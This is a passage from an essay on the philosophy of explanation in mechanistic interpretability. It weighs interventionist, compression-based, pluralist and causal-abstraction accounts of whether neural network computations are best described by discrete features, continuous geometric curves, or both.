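James Woodward's interventionist theory is more permissive than either of these. As *The Problem of Extra Mathematical Explanation* summarises it, an explanation provides information about what would be different if someone changed certain aspects of the situation, and one explanation is better than another if it provides more of this information. A neuron, a feature or a position on a curve can appear in such an explanation as long as changing it would change the outcome.

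By this standard, both descriptions explain Haiku's count, because researchers can use either one to predict what happens when they replace a count of 42 with another count. But the theory doesn't require both. If someone can calculate the effect of every change from the features and their directions, the curve adds no information, though it may make the calculation much easier.

The theory may also be too permissive. Geiger and colleagues point out that, under a minimal version of the theory, even a contrived match between a network and an algorithm looks "impeccable", because it gives researchers perfect control in principle. They also want an explanation to help predict how a network will handle new inputs or change with further training, so they favour simple, general algorithms, partly because a network that has to learn a hard task efficiently may also learn one.

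In the 1991 paper *Real Patterns*, Daniel Dennett proposed that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than listing every item. One of the paper's examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. A shape called a glider moves one square diagonally every four steps, so after 400 steps it will be 100 squares away. Anyone who recognises the glider can predict this without calculating what each cell does at each step.

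The days of the week contain two such patterns. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, listing the average activation for each day takes 7 × 4,096 = 28,672 numbers. If the averages lie on a circle, we need only its centre, two directions for its plane (scaled to its radius) and seven angles, or 3 × 4,096 + 7 = 12,295 numbers. The seven clusters that Gupta and colleagues found shorten the description of the activations for individual sentences, because we know roughly where an activation is once we know the day and the shift caused by the context.

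The circle describes how the days are arranged, and the clusters describe how sentences are distributed among them. Both patterns are real by Dennett's standard, and neither makes the other unnecessary. Dennett also accepted that two people who tolerate different errors could find different patterns in the same data, and that both could be real.

However, compression alone isn't enough for an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that a zip file may be no easier to understand than the original. They count a compression as an explanation only if it helps people understand. What counts as an explanation therefore depends partly on the audience, since how easily people understand something depends on the concepts they already have.

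### One correct explanation or several

Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless think that a network contains a single ideal explanation of its own behaviour, in terms of the structures it has learned. They call this the "ur-explanation". To qualify as mechanistic interpretability, in their view, an explanation must meet four conditions:

- It is about the model itself rather than a larger system that contains it, such as a chatbot with a search tool.
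- The things it mentions are real, as far as anyone knows.
- It traces a chain of causes from input to output without gaps.
- Evidence could show that it is false.

The third condition excludes explanations like the one about perpendicular directions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could still accept that one as an explanation of another type, because they don't claim that other kinds of interpretability are useless.

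They also define a standard called explanatory faithfulness, which requires an explanation to imply the network's activations at every layer as well as the right output. This excludes many false accounts, such as one in which Llama finds the month six months after August by moving halfway around a circle of months. But it can't distinguish Haiku's ten features from its curve, because both imply nearly the same activations. Even if the ur-explanation is unique, the test for it isn't precise enough to show which vocabulary it uses.

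Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has only one correct division into parts. They point out that researchers treat feature splitting as a problem because they expect to find one true list of features. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without expecting one correct division, and a part of one mechanism is often a mechanism itself. Williams and colleagues think none of these levels is more real than the others, and that researchers should judge a way of dividing a network by how well it helps them understand causes, make predictions and intervene.

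The comparison with biology doesn't quite fit features and curves. Haiku's ten features are directions that researchers can use to reconstruct its curve, not smaller parts of it in the way that cells are parts of an organ. A difference in purpose also can't explain all the differences between SAEs, since Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had the same purpose and still learned many different features.

Williams and colleagues draw on explanatory pluralism, the view that science often needs several models of the same thing. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell defends a version called integrative pluralism. One of Mitchell's examples is how insect colonies divide their work. Some models attribute the division to inherited differences in how readily individuals respond to a need, others to learning, and others to insects taking whatever work they come across in the nest. Each model describes what one cause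 would do on its own. Several causes may operate in a real colony, so scientists have to combine the models to explain what happens there.

Under weaker forms of pluralism, scientists might keep several theories only until the evidence favours one, or use different theories for different questions without trying to connect them. Stephen Kellert, Helen Longino and Kenneth Waters defend a stronger form, in which some things may have no single complete explanation, however much scientists learn.

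Critics worry that pluralism can become an excuse for not choosing. For example, someone could call the continuous ring of weekdays and the seven isolated states two useful perspectives and ignore the experiments that distinguish them. Integrative pluralism answers this worry well by requiring researchers to show how the accounts fit together in each case. They can do this for Haiku's count, since the ten features lie along the curve and the rotation accounts for the connections between count features and width features. But the two accounts of the weekdays don't fit together, because the positions between the days can't be both meaningful and meaningless to the network, so one account must be rejected, and the evidence is against the ring.

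### How two levels can both be true

Causal abstraction makes the idea of fitting two accounts together precise. It treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, meaning sets of variables with rules for how each depends on others. Let L be the network, H the simpler, higher-level algorithm, and i a change that someone makes to the network. The two fit together if, for every change allowed,

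τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Run gives the values of all the variables, τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's, and ω finds the change to the algorithm that corresponds to i. The condition is that we get the same result whether we change the network and translate the outcome, or translate the change and run the algorithm. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same condition to define when two causal models are compatible representations of one phenomenon.

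Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that checks whether the inputs in each of two pairs match, and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. For the first pair, one neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If each input is 0 or 1, the two activations are (0, 0) when the inputs match and (1, 0) or (0, 1) when they don't. In place of these two neurons, the algorithm has one variable whose value is either "match" or "no match".

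Suppose both pairs match, so the answer is "yes". If we overwrite the two neurons with either (1, 0) or (0, 1), the answer changes to "no", just as it does when we overwrite "match" with "no match" in the algorithm. The algorithm leaves out which input was larger, but it is still true of the network.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) distinguishes this kind of merging, which loses detail, from translation, which keeps all the detail and only divides the system into different variables. Switching between ten features and a position on Haiku's curve is close to a translation, at least for the average activations, so it is misleading to treat the curve as a higher level than the features. Reducing the characters remaining and the length of the next word to "break" or "do not break" moves up a level, because many combinations lead to the same decision.

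The equation also shows when a discrete description of something continuous is accurate. Suppose the later layers of a network respond only to the nearest day on the circle. Moving an activation by 10 degrees would then change nothing, moving it by 51 degrees would change the day, and a model with seven states would satisfy the equation. In the network that predicts video of Mountain Car, small movements along the curve shift the car slightly, so a model with seven positions would be only roughly right. For large language models, researchers usually have to accept some error. Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that the practical aim is an approximate abstraction.

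Causal abstraction therefore shows how a discrete account and a continuous one can both be true, but not that anyone needs both. Even if the seven-state model of the weekdays were a perfect abstraction of the network, someone with the full description of the network could do without the model.

### An argument that both are necessary

The case for needing both descriptions has to start from how networks compute:

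1. A network's operations act on particular coordinates or directions.
2. Some of the quantities they act on are continuous, and their values form curves or surfaces.
3. A description of the shape alone leaves out which coordinates the operations act on.
4. A list of discrete units alone leaves out how the values are arranged.
5. Explaining the computation requires both pieces of information.
6. A full explanation therefore needs both descriptions.

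The first step is true, because a ReLU acts on one neuron at a time and an attention head's matrices select particular directions. But this is a reason to describe neurons, or the directions that heads use, and an explanation could do that without mentioning the features of any particular SAE, or SAE features at all.

The second step is true only of some quantities, so the argument applies at best to some computations. The car's position in Mountain Car and the orientation of a curve in an image are continuous. Character counts are whole numbers, but Haiku represents neighbouring counts so similarly that a curve describes them well. The weekdays seem to be separate states, and nobody has found a curve for "say aluminum".

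Whether shape alone leaves out the coordinates depends on what we mean by shape. If we mean a table of distances, the third step is correct, because two layers with the same distances can give different results after a ReLU. But a researcher can also describe where a curve lies relative to the neurons' axes, which is still a geometric description and includes the coordinates.

The fourth step is the weakest because it depends on which theory of explanation is right. If a list includes each feature's direction and its strength for each input, we can calculate the distances from it, apart from the SAE's error. So if an explanation is complete once it includes all the relevant facts about a mechanism, we should reject this step. The step is more plausible if an explanation also has to reveal general patterns, because a table of 100 connections doesn't make it obvious that a single rotation produces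 them all, which is the complexity tax again.

The fifth step depends on the question. Tracing the features active in that sentence may be enough to explain why Haiku started a new line before "aluminum". To explain why the same attention head works for lines of 50 and 120 characters, we also need to know about the rotation. The answer to the first question isn't incomplete just because someone else might ask the second.

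The conclusion is therefore too strong. Some computations require information about both the coordinates and the arrangement of values, but a single description could contain both.

### Networks that turn angles into logic

Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) provide the best evidence that a network can need both kinds of information in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*. They trained small networks on tasks with continuous inputs and yes-or-no answers. In the main task, the input was two angles, each counted as "on" if it was between 0 and 180 degrees. The network had to compute XOR, answering "yes" if exactly one angle was on.

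The network received the cosine and sine of each angle. Each angle goes around its own circle, so the two together form a torus. Only the sign of each sine matters for the task, and the trained network gave the cosines weights close to zero, which folds each circle onto a line.

Brandon and colleagues measured how far the activation moved when an angle changed slightly. It moved a long way near 0 and 180 degrees, where the angle switches between on and off, and very little elsewhere. A single neuron would behave this way if it output tanh(3 sin θ), where θ is the angle and tanh levels off at −1 and 1.

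| Angle θ | Neuron's output |
|---|---|
| −90° | −0.995 |
| −45° | −0.972 |
| 0° | 0 |
| 45° | 0.972 |
| 90° | 0.995 |

The neuron's output is continuous, but it behaves almost like a switch. Increasing the angle from −45 to 45 degrees changes the output by 1.94, while increasing it by another 45 degrees changes the output by only 0.02.

At the output, the stretching followed the logical task instead. In networks trained on AND, where the answer is "yes" only if both angles are on, the hidden activation moved furthest near every boundary between on and off, but the output moved furthest only where the correct answer changed. If one angle is off, moving the other across a boundary does not change the answer. Brandon and colleagues found the same difference between hidden activation and output in networks trained on OR, and when the inputs lay on a flat plane instead of a torus. They conclude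 that these networks first turn continuous inputs into discrete ones and then apply logic to the results.

The starting weights affected how well the networks learned this. Brandon and colleagues trained networks with 100 hidden neurons on part of the torus and tested them on the rest. Networks that started with small weights ignored the irrelevant inputs and gave correct answers on the unseen part. Those that started with large weights kept a mostly random geometry and failed there. Only the networks with the simple structure handled unseen angles, which fits the idea that a good explanation should help to predict behaviour on new inputs.

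These results support a division of labour more than the joint-necessity argument. Geometry explains how an angle becomes "on" or "off", and logic explains what happens to the two results. Each stage has one natural description, so the whole computation needs both. In Haiku's line breaking, by contrast, features and a curve describe the same stage. The final decision to break the line is still discrete, so that computation also turns continuous quantities into a yes-or-no answer.

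The division into stages isn't universal either. When Brandon and colleagues compared networks with one and two hidden layers on XOR, both performed about equally well. The larger network separated the two jobs, but the smaller one had to do them together, and its geometry showed both at once. They also chose tasks with continuous inputs and discrete answers, so the networks had to convert one into the other at some point. They describe their work as "mostly descriptive", and they didn't change the geometry to test whether the answers would change as predicted.

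### A single vocabulary for both

If a full explanation needs both kinds of information, a richer vocabulary might express both. Its basic unit could be a subspace that is either in use or not and, when in use, holds a continuous position. A circuit would then consist of connections that specify how the position in one unit affects the position in another. A single connection, a rotation from the count unit to the width unit, would describe Haiku's boundary heads. An ordinary feature would be a one-dimensional unit.

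Block-sparse featurizers describe activations in roughly this way, and Langdon and Engel's latent circuits have a similar structure, with directions as nodes and connections between them. The vocabulary would suit a mechanist because the units are parts and the connections are activities. It could also include the rotations that make the geometric description shorter.

A defender of joint necessity could reply that this only puts two descriptions into one language. This is partly true, since the new vocabulary would still distinguish which units are active from where the activation lies within each of them. But scientists routinely combine discrete and continuous information in one theory. For example, a chemist describes a molecule by listing its atoms and giving the distances and angles between them, and this is generally considered a single account of the molecule.

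The more serious difficulty is practical, because block-sparse featurizers still split and merge features wrongly, and language may need a different kind of unit. Kästner and Crook are optimistic about such gaps because inventing new concepts is an ordinary part of science. Until someone invents such concepts for language models, a researcher explaining how Haiku breaks lines will have to use a curve for the character count and an ordinary feature for "say aluminum".
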